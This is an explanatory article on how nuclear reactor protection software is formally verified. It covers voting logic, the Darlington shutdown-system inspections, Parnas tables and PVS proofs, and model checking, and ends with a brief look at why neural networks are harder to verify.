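# Formal Verification of Nuclear Reactor Protection Software and Its Limits for Neural Networks

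## What a reactor protection system does and what can be proved about its software

A reactor protection system is the equipment and software that detect dangerous conditions in a nuclear plant and shut the reactor down or start emergency functions such as core cooling. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. The system reads pressures, temperatures, flows and neutron power, and compares each reading with a limit. Most of the time, the readings are within their limits and the system takes no action.

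Early systems did this with relays and analogue electronics, while newer ones often use computers. A particular worry with software is that a mistake can go unnoticed for years until one combination of readings exposes it. But trip logic is fairly small, and its designers can say exactly what it should do. It is therefore well suited to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Neural networks are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from data and not from a written design.

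### From sensor to shutdown

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the whole signal path through a design by the manufacturer Combustion Engineering. The plant has four redundant channels, each with its own measuring and deciding equipment. In each channel, a sensor measures a quantity such as reactor coolant pressure, and a device with two output states, called a bistable, compares the measurement with a set limit. The bistable keeps a group of relays energised while the reading is acceptable. When the reading reaches the limit, the relays lose power and their contacts open.

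Those contacts sit in six small circuits, one for each pair of channels: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. If both channels in any pair have reached the limit, that pair's circuit cuts the power to the relays that control the trip breakers. The breakers open and cut the current to the magnetic jacks that hold up the control rods, so the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Both channels must have reached the limit for the same quantity, so low pressure in one channel and high power in another do not cause a trip.

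Every step from the bistable onwards works by losing power, so a failed power supply pushes the system towards shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a similar signal path in Westinghouse plants, with two parallel sets of voting logic between the instruments and the breakers. A computer-based system replaces the bistables and relay circuits with a program that does the same job.

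A system separate from the protection system handles ordinary power control, making continual small adjustments to keep the plant at the output its operators want. US rules require this separation so that a fault in control cannot disable protection, and Combustion Engineering even gave the two systems different detectors. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes the shutdown systems at Canada's Darlington plant as watchdogs, with a separate computer for process control. The separation also makes proofs easier, because the logic that needs to be proved doesn't include the complicated work of running a power station.

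A protection system can fail to trip when the reactor needs it, which could be catastrophic, or it can act when nothing is wrong, which engineers call spurious actuation. Lawford and Wassyng point out that after a spurious actuation, coal or gas plants have to make up the lost power. Spurious actuation can also be dangerous. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reviews more than a decade of checking instrumentation and control (I&C) designs at VTT, Finland's technical research centre. VTT judged that some of the spurious actuations it found could have reduced the options for controlling an accident or led to a leak of radioactive material.

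Preventing missed trips can make false trips more likely, and the NRC's manual uses this tradeoff to explain why there are four channels. With one channel, a sensor stuck at a healthy reading prevents the trip. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, one stuck sensor doesn't prevent a trip, but a false alarm from either channel shuts the plant down. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote tolerate one bad sensor of either kind. But when technicians test one of the three, they put it in the tripped state, so a false alarm from either of the others shuts the plant down. A fourth channel lets technicians take one out of service while the other three still vote two-out-of-three.

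### The two-out-of-four vote, checked completely

Each of the four channels either votes for a trip or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations of votes. Here are all of them.

| Channels voting for a trip | Which ones | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | No trip |
| One | A, B, C, D | 4 | No trip |
| Two | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | 6 | Trip |
| Three | ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | 4 | Trip |
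| Four | ABCD | 1 | Trip |

Eleven combinations trip the reactor and five do not. The requirement behind the table is "trip if and only if at least two channels vote for it". The six relay circuits compute something that looks different:

trip = (A and B) or (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D) or (C and D)

Evaluating the formula for each of the 16 combinations and comparing the results with the table shows whether the circuits meet the requirement. This takes a few minutes by hand and covers every case.

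If a designer forgets the last circuit, the one for C and D, the shortened formula still gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 cases. These include every case with three votes, because any three channels contain at least one of the other pairs. The formula is wrong only when C and D vote for a trip and A and B do not. Someone who tried a handful of combinations could easily miss this error, but working through all 16 would reveal it.

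This small exercise has all the parts of a formal verification. The formula is a model, a precise mathematical description of the system. The requirement is a property, a precise statement of what the system must always do or never do. The case of C and D voting alone is a counterexample, an input or a sequence of events that violates the property. And if the check runs through every case without meeting a counterexample, the result is a proof. (It's a proof about healthy channels. A channel that has failed and votes wrongly needs an analysis of its own.)

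The method still works with more measurements. The Combustion Engineering design has ten different trips, so its four channels produce 40 separate votes, which have about a trillion combinations. These do not all need checking, because votes count together only when they concern the same quantity. The logic therefore splits into ten copies of the same 16-case table, plus the rule that any one of the ten can trip the reactor.

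### Where hand checking stops

The table works because the right answer depends only on the current votes. Real trip logic has memory, so the right answer also depends on what happened earlier.

The overpower trip in the NRC's manual is a good example because its limit moves. When the reactor is at 20% power, the limit is 30%. As the operators raise power, an alarm sounds at 26%. They then press a button in each channel, which raises the limit to 40%. They repeat this until the limit reaches its maximum of 106.5%. When power falls, the limit follows it down automatically. A reading of 35% should therefore trip the reactor unless the operators have already pressed the buttons, and a table of present readings does not show whether they have.

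Timers increase the number of cases even more. Suppose a reading must stay high for three seconds before its channel votes, so that a brief sensor flicker doesn't cause a vote. If the computer repeats its calculation every 50 milliseconds, the timer in each channel has 61 possible values, from 0 to 60. Four independent timers have 61⁴ combinations, about 13.8 million. Each can occur with any of the 16 combinations of high and normal readings, so there are more than 220 million cases instead of 16.

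Reactor software can also contain feedback, which is visible in the function block diagrams usually used to program it. A function block diagram shows control logic as standard blocks joined by signal lines, and a tool generates the code from it. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, call such diagrams the prevailing way to program reactor protection. In TELEPERM XS, which the French company Framatome makes, engineers assemble diagrams from more than 100 types of block. The paper's example is an ordinary controller with 17 blocks. Three of them form a loop: one adds two signals, one switches between two signals, and one delays a signal. The result of each cycle goes back in as an input to the next, so the value in the loop can depend on every reading since the system started.

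Pakonen describes a model from a Finnish project that covered several related safety functions and contained only 56 function blocks. The model had 6.6 × 10¹³ reachable states, which are the distinct situations the logic can get into. A person checking one state per second would need about two million years. VTT used model checking, an automatic and exhaustive search of a model's reachable states for a violation of a property, and the search took between 5 and 15 seconds depending on the property.

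### Proof, testing and the real plant

Testing runs the actual system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. It is indispensable, but its results can't be generalized as safely for software as for most physical things. If a steel beam holds ten tonnes and then twenty, it is safe to assume that it holds fifteen. In a program, however, a single mistyped number can produce wrong answers for one narrow range of inputs and right answers on both sides of it. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, states that the digital nature of these systems rules out interpolating between test results.

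Spurious actuation shows the difference between testing and model checking most clearly. An engineer can test that the system trips when it should by setting up the dangerous condition, but showing by test that it never trips when it shouldn't would require trying every harmless condition in every order. Pakonen counts 66 confirmed design issues that VTT found by model checking in Finnish nuclear projects up to 2020, and 22 of them concerned spurious actuation. This is decent evidence that exhaustive search finds a kind of fault that other methods have trouble excluding, though it doesn't show how common such faults are in reactors generally, because VTT chose which functions and properties to check.

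A proof is about a model of the system, and it covers every case the model allows but no others. Pakonen acknowledges a large omission in VTT's commercial projects, which treated the logic as if it ran "in a vacuum", on hardware that never breaks. The property being proved can also be the wrong one. The regulators' task force warns that mathematical analysis can only compare a system with a reference, which may not reflect what nuclear safety needs.

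The 16-case proof establishes that the formula trips on two or more votes. The plant will do the same only if the circuits or code match the formula, the sensors measure what they are meant to measure, and the breakers open. The proof also doesn't show that the pressure limit is low enough to protect the fuel, which is a question of physics. Lawford and Wassyng conclude that formal verification should never be a reason to test less, because only testing exercises the real system.

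### What the standards require

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) apply to this software in much of the world. IEC 61513 covers a plant's instrumentation and control as a whole, and IEC 60880 covers the software of systems that perform the functions most important to safety. Berard and Kreckel write that most national authorities require the IEC standards, but the regulators' task force records that Belgium and Sweden use both in most cases without making them mandatory. The task force's list for South Korea includes only American standards.

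The third edition of IEC 61513 came out on 18 June 2026, replacing the 2011 edition. In its summary, IEC (2026) stresses complete and precise requirements that follow from the plant's safety goals. A formal proof has to start from such requirements. The revision of IEC 60880, which is to replace the 2006 edition, reached the formal approval stage in January 2026. The aims that IEC (2026) lists for this revision include catching up with two decades of software engineering, but they don't mention formal proof.

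Neither standard seems to demand a proof. The 2006 text of IEC 60880, which Europe adopted as *EN 60880:2009* (2009), has a full chapter on software verification and sets requirements for every stage from specification to modification. According to its introduction, it sets out principles and does not commit to particular techniques. Still, according to Berard and Kreckel, the standards forbid certain programming practices in the most critical functions, such as programs that call themselves, and IEC 60880 requires protection against errors that translation tools might introduce.

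The regulators' task force says that at the end of each development phase, someone must verify the phase's output against its input specification. For safety systems, the people who plan and do this work must be independent of the team that wrote the software, and they must combine different methods, including running the code. The task force lists formal verification among practices that most members support but may not all apply. It recommends formal verification "in addition to the requirements of IEC 60880", which suggests that the standard does not already require it. The members also doubt that it could replace the other methods, because they think correctness can be proved for certain requirements but not, in practice, for a whole software system with its operating system and communications.

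Outside the nuclear sector, the general standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, also recommends formal methods for its most demanding safety level without requiring them. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) attributes this to major European companies repeatedly blocking attempts to make formal methods compulsory. So most proofs about reactor software exist because a regulator, a utility or a supplier decided they were worth having.

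### Two neurons

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters. A training program fits these parameters to data, replacing rules that a programmer would otherwise write. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum. In a common design, it outputs zero instead if the sum is negative.

An invented network with two neurons takes a temperature *t* and a power *p* as inputs, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

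- first neuron: *h*₁ = max(0, *t* + *p* − 1)
- second neuron: *h*₂ = max(0, *t* − *p*)
- score: *s* = *h*₁ + 0.5 × *h*₂

The reactor trips when *s* is at least 0.42. One property to check is that the reactor trips whenever *t* is 0.9 or more. A tester holds *t* at 0.9 and tries *p* at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The scores are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.9, so the reactor trips all six times. But at *p* = 0.1 the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 0.8, and the score is 0.40, so the reactor doesn't trip even though it is hot. The same failure occurs whenever *p* is strictly between 0.06 and 0.14, which is not obvious from the formulas.

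Algebra can both find the gap and prove that a repair works. For any *t* of 0.9 or more, the score is lowest at *p* = 1 − *t*, where the first neuron is about to switch on. The score there is *t* − 0.5, which is at least 0.4. Lowering the trip threshold from 0.42 to 0.40 therefore makes the property hold for every temperature and power in the range, including the infinitely many combinations that nobody tested.

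Properties of a trained network can still be proved, because the network is a mathematical function and a property of it is either true or false, as with the two-out-of-four vote. But useful networks are much larger, with thousands of neurons or many more, each of which can be on or off. Specifying the property to prove is a harder problem. The designers of the vote could write down what it should do before anyone built it. People often use a network because they have many examples but no such specification, so there may be no complete definition of correct behavior to check the network against.

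The regulators' task force holds that its positions still apply to machine learning, which leaves engineers to work out how a neural network could meet them. That depends on which of the guarantees available for hand-written trip logic still hold when part of the logic is learned.

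## Writing requirements as mathematical tables: the Darlington shutdown systems

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The other injects gadolinium nitrate solution, which also absorbs neutrons, into the moderator, the liquid that slows neutrons down. Each system has three channels and shuts the reactor down when two of them signal a trip. These were the first shutdown systems in Canada in which software made the whole trip decision. The plant's owner had to compare that software mathematically with its requirements before the regulator would license the plant.

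Most accounts of the Darlington work come from people who took part in it. The main exception is *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* by Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), which draws on interviews with the utility and the regulator in June 1992, but the regulator paid for Craigen's part of the survey.

### Why the regulator doubted the software

The utility, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), expected computers to cost less than hard-wired logic and to be easier to change late in the project. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle when Ontario Hydro asked in 1982. The developers wrote about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for the rod system, 13,000 lines of Pascal for the injection system, and 6,000 lines of assembler across both. Other counts differ, probably because some include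 comments. Craigen and colleagues asked for exact figures and learned that the rod system had 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 13,065 lines of comments.

The Board's doubts grew gradually. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers were not always following their development plan, and the Board complained that coding had begun before the specification came out. In 1987 its reviewers found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the software met its requirements. The Board then hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario, who decided that the documentation was too poor for anyone to review the code properly. Experts in the United States, Britain, France and Germany all told the Board there might be a serious problem. By the end of 1988, even Ontario Hydro's internal review had concluded that the software compared poorly with IEC 880,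 the forerunner of IEC 60880.

The usual ways of making nuclear equipment reliable didn't help much with safety-critical software. Asmis, who directed the regulator's division that had to accept or reject such software, explains why in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. Three copies of one program all make the same mistake, and separate teams of programmers tend to make related mistakes too. Extra error checks add code that itself needs analysis. The Board therefore wanted an inspection with a mathematical basis.

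Parnas first recommended restructuring the software so that reviewers could understand each part separately. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They had modelled the programs on the hardware shutdown system at the Bruce station, knew of no safety problem in the programs, and feared a rewrite would introduce new errors. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher hired by Ontario Hydro, thought the code was generally reviewable, although the Board's chronology describes her findings as basically similar to the Board's. In January 1989, with the licence at stake, Parnas proposed a way to inspect the existing code.

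### The inspection of 1989 and 1990

The proposal needed three teams for each system (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, 2011). One team wrote out what the system had to do as mathematical tables, starting from the existing documents and what experienced engineers knew. A second team wrote tables from the code, giving each subprogram's outputs in terms of its inputs. A third team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. The teams then walked the Board's staff through the results.

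Tables can describe code because any piece of code that finishes running computes a mathematical function from the starting values of its variables to their final values. Suppose a routine adds two readings *x* and *y*, halves the sum, stores the result in a temporary variable, and sets a trip flag if that variable exceeds a limit *L*. The routine's table needs only two rows: the flag becomes true if (*x* + *y*)/2 > *L*, and otherwise it keeps its old value. The table leaves out the temporary variable and the order of the steps, so an inspector can compare it with a requirement.

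The teams did this by hand, using a spreadsheet program to lay out the tables. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, an engineer who worked on the inspection, gives an example in which 34 executable lines of code needed about 21 pages of tables. Kelly recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. Craigen and colleagues put the total at 35 person-years, with 25 to 30 people working at one point. The specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders. One consultant who had planned to stay six weeks was there for nearly ten months. Richard Taylor, who checked the proofs for the Board, ended up writing many of his own and asked questions wherever his results differed.

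The participants disagree about how much the inspection found. Parnas told the interviewers that it exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the writing of the requirements tables at AECL, remembered no major discrepancies. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the teams changed the code in a few instances where safety was an issue. A separate fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to the code that could cause it, found no hazardous errors but led to 42 changes.

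The Board licensed the plant for full power in February 1990. In its letter, the Board called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the Board was satisfied that the existing code would work, but thought that checking even a modest change would mean repeating the whole inspection. The first licence therefore allowed no changes to the shutdown systems.

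### The four-variable model

Comparing requirements with a program is awkward because they concern different things. Requirements are about pressures and control rods, whereas a program handles only numbers in a computer's memory. Parnas and his colleague Madey connected the two with what they called the four-variable model. Its four variables are really four groups of quantities:

- *M*, the monitored quantities in the plant, such as the coolant's actual pressure
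- *I*, the inputs that the program reads
- *O*, the outputs that the program writes
- *C*, the controlled quantities in the plant, such as the signal that releases the rods

Four relations link these groups. REQ gives the value that *C* should have for each *M*, so it is the requirement. IN describes how sensors and converters turn *M* into *I*. SOF is the software, which turns *I* into *O*, and OUT describes how the output hardware turns *O* into *C*. The system is correct if going through the hardware and software gives the same result as the requirement:

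REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The symbol ∘ means "after", so the right-hand side applies IN first, then SOF, then OUT. Since IN is part of the condition, a program can do what its programmers intended and still fail it because they misunderstood a sensor.

Lawford and Wassyng follow one temperature through the left half of the model. When the coolant is at 500.3 kelvin, the sensor produces 3.4 volts, which a converter turns into the number 2785. Part of the program then converts 2785 back into a temperature, 500 kelvin, which the trip logic can use.

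This suggests a way to divide the proof, which Lawford, Froebel and Moum (2001) set out in *Application of Tabular Methods*. The software has an input part, a part that makes the decisions and an output part, so SOF = SOFout ∘ SOFreq ∘ SOFin. Two further functions translate between the plant and the program. AbstM turns the real monitored quantities into the program's versions of them, and AbstC does the same for the controlled quantities. The verifiers then have three smaller conditions to prove:

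1. AbstM = SOFin ∘ IN
2. AbstC ∘ REQ = SOFreq ∘ AbstM
3. OUT ∘ SOFout ∘ AbstC leaves every controlled quantity unchanged

Together these give the original condition. In OUT ∘ SOFout ∘ SOFreq ∘ SOFin ∘ IN, we can replace the last two terms with AbstM by condition 1, then replace SOFreq ∘ AbstM with AbstC ∘ REQ by condition 2. This leaves OUT ∘ SOFout ∘ AbstC ∘ REQ, which is REQ by condition 3.

Condition 3 also rules out a trivial way to satisfy condition 2. If AbstC translated "trip" and "no trip" into the same number, a program that always produced that number would satisfy condition 2 but not condition 3, because the output hardware could not distinguish the two.

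Trip logic has memory, so the model also has to include time. The Darlington teams divided time into equal ticks, at least ten times shorter than any interval that mattered. At each tick, the requirement determines an output and the next state from the current measurements and a stored state. If the requirement and the program start in matching states, and one tick from any matching states always gives the same output and matching next states, they will always match. The verifiers therefore only had to compare them over a single tick.

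### Tables without gaps or overlaps

REQ for a whole shutdown system is too large to write as one formula, so the teams split it into many functions and wrote most of them as tables. Each row has a condition and a result, and the function gives the result from the row whose condition is true. The following table comes from a simplified pressure trip, with a limit of 2450, in the paper by Lawford and colleagues.

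| Pressure | Result |
|---|---|
| 2400 or below | Not tripped |
| Above 2400 and below 2450 | Same as at the previous tick |
| 2450 or above | Tripped |

The middle row is a dead band, a range in which the trip keeps its previous state. Without it, a pressure hovering around 2450 could switch the trip on and off repeatedly. If the pressure reads 2390, 2430, 2455, 2430 and 2399 at successive ticks, the results are not tripped, not tripped, tripped, tripped and not tripped. The two readings of 2430 give different results because the system had already tripped before the second one.

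A table has to pass two checks before it defines a function. If its conditions are *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ*:

- Completeness: *c*₁ or *c*₂ or … or *cₙ* is always true, so some row covers every case.
- Disjointness: *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* are never both true when *i* and *j* are different, so no two rows cover the same case.

Suppose the last row of the pressure table read "above 2450". The rows would then cover pressures of at most 2400, between 2400 and 2450, and above 2450, so the completeness check would fail, but only at exactly 2450. A program written from this table would still do something at that pressure, but perhaps nobody would have decided what. Now suppose the middle row read "2400 or above and below 2450". The first two rows would both apply, but only at exactly 2400. If the system had already tripped, one row would clear the trip and the other would keep it.

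The Darlington redesign produced a subtler overlap. Some trips matter only at high power, so the logic switches them on when power rises to one level and off when it falls to a lower one. The requirements had a separate table for each such trip, with fixed numbers. A developer noticed that the tables were nearly identical and wrote a single general one, with the two levels *K*in and *K*out as inputs:

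| Power | Is the trip active? |
|---|---|
| *K*out or below | No |
| Above *K*out and below *K*in | Same as before |
| *K*in or above | Yes |

The team checked this table with PVS, a theorem prover from the research institute SRI International. A person states a claim and guides the program towards a proof, and the program carries out the logical steps and rejects invalid ones. PVS works on formulas rather than searching through states as model checking does, so one proof can cover every real number.

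PVS generated the disjointness condition automatically but could not prove it, because it could not rule out the case *K*in ≤ power ≤ *K*out. If both levels and the power are 50, for example, the first row gives "no" and the last row gives "yes". The developer had assumed that *K*in would always be larger than *K*out, as it was in the original tables, but had not written this down. A later programmer could have reused the routine without knowing this. One repair was to state in the table's definition that *K*out must be less than *K*in. PVS then proved both checks and required a proof of that inequality wherever anyone used the table.

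The tables also had to be readable by nuclear engineers, and the ones from 1989 were not. According to *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003), a newcomer suggested turning the tables sideways so that people could read them from left to right like ordinary text, and this worked surprisingly well. The team also removed most of the special symbols and let tables contain ordinary phrases, each defined mathematically elsewhere.

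One such phrase described whether an operator had requested or cancelled a particular limit on neutron power, using an ON button and an OFF button. Its four-row table defines the phrase as "requested" if the operator presses ON, alone or with OFF, and "cancelled" if the operator presses only OFF. If the operator presses neither, nothing changes. An engineer could read the main table without these details, and a verifier could still look them up. Wassyng and Lawford came to believe that finding a notation people in industry would accept was about as important as the mathematics.

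### The redesign and its block theorems

Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote their own standard for safety-critical software in the early 1990s. Its first principle is that developers must use mathematical functions to document what the software has to do. The two companies then redesigned the software of both shutdown systems, finishing in early 1999.

This time the designers followed Parnas's original advice and used information hiding. They listed the things that were likely to change and confined each one to a single module. They also gave constants as ranges where they could, so that changing a value within its range would not require new proofs. The rod system alone had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 60 modules. Each system's requirements document ran to about 400 pages and its design document to more than 500, and both consisted mainly of tables.

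Designers had to consider speed and future changes, so they often divided the work differently from the requirements. To make comparison possible, they wrote supplementary tables that restated the requirements in blocks matching those of the design, which let verifiers check one block at a time. A block theorem is the claim that a block's design table and its requirements table agree for every input, once the verifier has translated between their variables. Custom tools extracted the tables from word-processor files and generated the theorems for PVS.

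For the pressure trip, the requirement uses the real pressure *P*, but the program receives only whole numbers. The converter rounds *P* down, which mathematicians write as ⌊*P*⌋. Leaving out a trivial translation between "tripped" and "true", the block theorem is

for every *P* and every previous state *s*: requirement(*P*, *s*) = design(⌊*P*⌋, *s*)

The two tables have the same limits and the same dead band, but the theorem is false. If *P* is 2400.5 and the system has already tripped, the requirement keeps it tripped, because 2400.5 is inside the dead band. The program receives 2400 and clears the trip. No program could avoid this error, because its input is 2400 whether *P* is 2400 or 2400.5, and the requirement specifies a different output for each.

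In practice this doesn't matter, because the sensors are accurate only to within 5 units. The verifiers accepted such designs based on careful written arguments. Lawford and colleagues also describe how to put the tolerance into the theorem, by requiring the design's output to match the required output for at least one pressure within 5 units of the real one. The design now passes at 2400.5, because 2400 is close enough. But a design that had not yet tripped at 2454 would also satisfy the weaker theorem, since 2449 is within 5 units. Whoever sets the limit has to leave room for that. The project's tools could not generate theorems with tolerances, so the verifiers handled tolerances by hand.

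A second failed proof exposed a real mistake. The system had to send a status flag every five seconds, and the flag had to be true if the pressure sensor had tripped at any time in that interval. In the proposed design, the program cleared the flag after each transmission and set it again only when the pressure was at 2450 or more. If the pressure then stayed between 2400 and 2450, the trip remained in force while the flag was false. Lawford and colleagues think thorough testing should also have caught this, but the proof attempt revealed it before anyone had written the code.

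The verifiers were engineers who had never used a theorem prover before, and they took a one-week course in PVS. For each system, one person needed less than two weeks to do the block proofs and write up the discrepancies. The team could rerun all the proofs overnight whenever a document changed, and the failed proofs showed where the change mattered. The regulator checked the redesign by examining part of the work in detail, and the developers could not predict which part it would choose.

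### The argument about cost

The original inspection was expensive, although its exact cost is disputed. Craigen and colleagues give a total of about 16 million Canadian dollars for the shutdown computers, including hardware, a quarter of it for verification. The delay probably cost far more. They estimate that problems with the shutdown system delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and that each month cost Ontario Hydro 20 million dollars in interest. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save 1 million dollars. Parnas pointed out that the plant also had mechanical problems, including vibration, so the software was not the only cause of delay.

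Kelly gives much higher figures. He writes that the utility spent more than 18 million dollars proving the software correct, that the regulator then demanded a rewrite, and that more than 30 million dollars bought "no increase in safety". The 18 million matches a rough calculation elsewhere in his talk, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at 100 dollars an hour. That is far more labour than the 35 person-years in the outside survey, so either the two estimates count different things or one of them is wrong. His claim about safety is hard to reconcile with Parnas's account of a major error, though Ontario Hydro and AECL shared Kelly's view that the system had been good enough without formal methods.

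Lawford and Wassyng reply that critics use the cost of the first project to dismiss tables in general. They argue that any formal method would have struggled with software whose developers had not planned for verification, and that the redesign is the fairer test. This is reasonable, and the two weeks of proof per system seem to support it, but that time doesn't include writing the tables. Much of the redesign's effort went into preparing documents, and Lawford and colleagues don't give a total for the project, so we can't tell how much cheaper the second approach was. The regulator would have required some of this paperwork anyway.

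There is less disagreement about tools. Kelly thinks formal methods need them to be economically feasible, and Wassyng and Lawford call their own methods "just too costly" without them. Craigen and colleagues thought that the provers available in 1989 could already have saved money. Parnas believed that rewriting the software first would have shortened the verification. Much of the original cost therefore probably came from doing the proofs by hand on code that wasn't designed for them, and less from the tables themselves.

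### The work that PVS did not do

PVS proved roughly 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the redesign. The rest needed reasoning about timing or the order in which the main program called its parts, which people did by hand. They also manually handled tolerances, sequences of events and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. For most of the program, the verifiers derived tables from the code themselves and compared them with the design, much as in 1989.

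Timing caused trouble even in the requirements, which stated how often the system had to respond to each measurement but not how this applied to some intermediate calculations. Wassyng and Lawford report that one group took the missing figure to mean that any delay was acceptable, while another took it to mean that no delay was. Each group defended its reading by citing the precision of the mathematics, and the designers produced something significantly different from what the verifiers expected.

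The regulator also gave little credit for using PVS. It would not let a tool be the only evidence for a safety claim unless the tool had been built as rigorously as the shutdown software or had a long record of reliable use. PVS met neither condition, so the team repeated by hand everything it had proved with the tools. Wassyng and colleagues suggest that a second theorem prover could provide the extra evidence.

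The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, had not been proved correct either. Asmis writes that in the original inspection the Board judged such tools reliable from their record in service and checked them through testing. Kelly lists the compiler among the "real issues" that the formal process ignored, along with timing and the small operating program on which the injection system's software ran. He adds that the teams concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and paid too little attention to whether the system met its objectives.

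The one-tick proofs are also limited to showing that a design keeps following its requirements, and can't show that the behavior those requirements specify is sensible over a long sequence of events. *Software tools for safety-critical software development* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2005) puts model checking at the top of its list of tools to add, because model checking could check the requirements over many ticks.

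## Checking every reachable state of the trip logic

Model checking follows the logic over many ticks, through every sequence of events that its model allows. An analyst supplies the model and a property to check, and a program called a model checker searches automatically. If the property fails, the program produces a counterexample that the analyst can replay step by step.

### A small trip memory

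Suppose trip logic runs in cycles and trips the reactor when the channels' vote has been on for two cycles in a row. The trip then stays on until an operator presses a reset button. Between cycles, the logic must store whether the vote was on and whether the trip was on. These two values make up its state, so it has four possible states.

The model checker treats the logic as a state machine, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of inputs. Here the inputs are the vote and the reset button, and the designer has written this rule:

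trip = ((vote and previous vote) or previous trip) and not reset

The property to check is that the trip is on whenever the vote is on in both the current and previous cycles. The search starts with the vote and the trip both off. It tries all four combinations of inputs, records any new states, and repeats the process from each of them.

| Round | New state |
|---|---|
| Start | Vote off, trip off |
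| 1 | Vote on, trip off |
| 2 | Vote on, trip on |
| 3 | Vote off, trip on |
| 4 | None |

In round 2, the search also meets a violation. If the vote is on in cycles 1 and 2, and the operator presses reset in cycle 2, the trip stays off. Those two cycles are the counterexample, and they reveal that the button can hold off a trip the reactor needs. One repair is to let the button clear only an old trip:

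trip = (vote and previous vote) or (previous trip and not reset)

A new search reaches the same four states. Each state allows four combinations of inputs, which makes 16 possible steps, and the property holds in all of them. Round 4 finds no new states, so a longer sequence of events can't reach any others. Checking the 16 steps therefore proves the property for sequences of any length.

### "Always", "next" and "once"

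An ordinary logical formula describes a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other moments, and three of them are enough to express many reactor properties. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies".

- G means "always". The property G ¬(open ∧ close) forbids the logic ever to order a valve to open and close at the same time.
- X means "in the next cycle". The property of the trip memory is G((vote ∧ X vote) → X trip): if the vote is on now and in the next cycle, the trip is on in the next cycle.
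- O means "at least once, now or in the past". The property G(trip → O vote) allows the trip to be on only if the vote has been on at some point, so it rules out a trip that starts without any vote.

The last of these concerns spurious actuation, and the analyst has to write it separately because logic that kept the reactor tripped all the time would satisfy the second property. In *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021) note that requirements documents usually leave out self-evident requirements such as "the system shall not actuate spuriously". They recommend considering unwanted behaviour separately, and show that a property about unwanted behaviour is often the mirror image of a property about wanted behaviour. If a request must lead to an immediate response, the mirror image is that a response implies a request. If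 the response must follow three cycles after the request, the mirror image is that a response implies a request three cycles earlier.

The "once" property is the most widely usable mirror image, but it accepts some trips that have no new vote behind them. If a real vote tripped the reactor last year and an operator then reset it, a trip today without any vote still satisfies G(trip → O vote), because the formula accepts a vote at any earlier time. A stricter version requires a new vote after the last completed trip, but it is longer and easier to get wrong.

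Checking for some faults requires another kind of formula. In one Finnish design, two connected safety functions could get stuck, with the first permanently on and the second permanently off. Computation tree logic can express the property needed to check for this because it can refer to different possible futures. The formula AG EF ¬A means that from every reachable state, it is possible to reach a state in which function A is off. A counterexample leads to a state from which no sequence of inputs can switch A off.

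### Handling huge numbers of states

The trip memory has four states, but every extra on/off signal can double the number. VTT's models attach a validity bit to each signal, marking it as sound or faulty. An on/off signal therefore has four combinations, and 20 independent signals have about 1.1 trillion. Timers and remembered measurements multiply the number of states further. Computer scientists call this problem state explosion.

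Analysts can reduce the number of states by simplifying measurements. NuSMV, the free model checker that VTT uses, handles only whole numbers, so an analyst may replace a continuous temperature with one value below a limit and one above it. A Hungarian team checking a TELEPERM XS design restricted the inputs to the most significant failure scenario, which left 46,811 states. A proof under such a restriction covers only that scenario.

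Symbolic model checking represents a whole set of states with one formula, instead of listing them, and calculates all their successors together. In the trip memory, the starting set is "vote off and trip off". After one round the set of reached states is "trip off", after two it is "trip off or vote on", and after three it is every state. A fourth round leaves the formula unchanged, so the search ends. This saves no work with only four states, but in a model with 40 on/off signals, the short formula "trip on" describes about 550 billion states.

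NuSMV stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is like a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, with identical parts stored only once. If the variables always come in the same order, two formulas that describe the same set have the same diagram, so NuSMV can easily detect when a round has added no new states.

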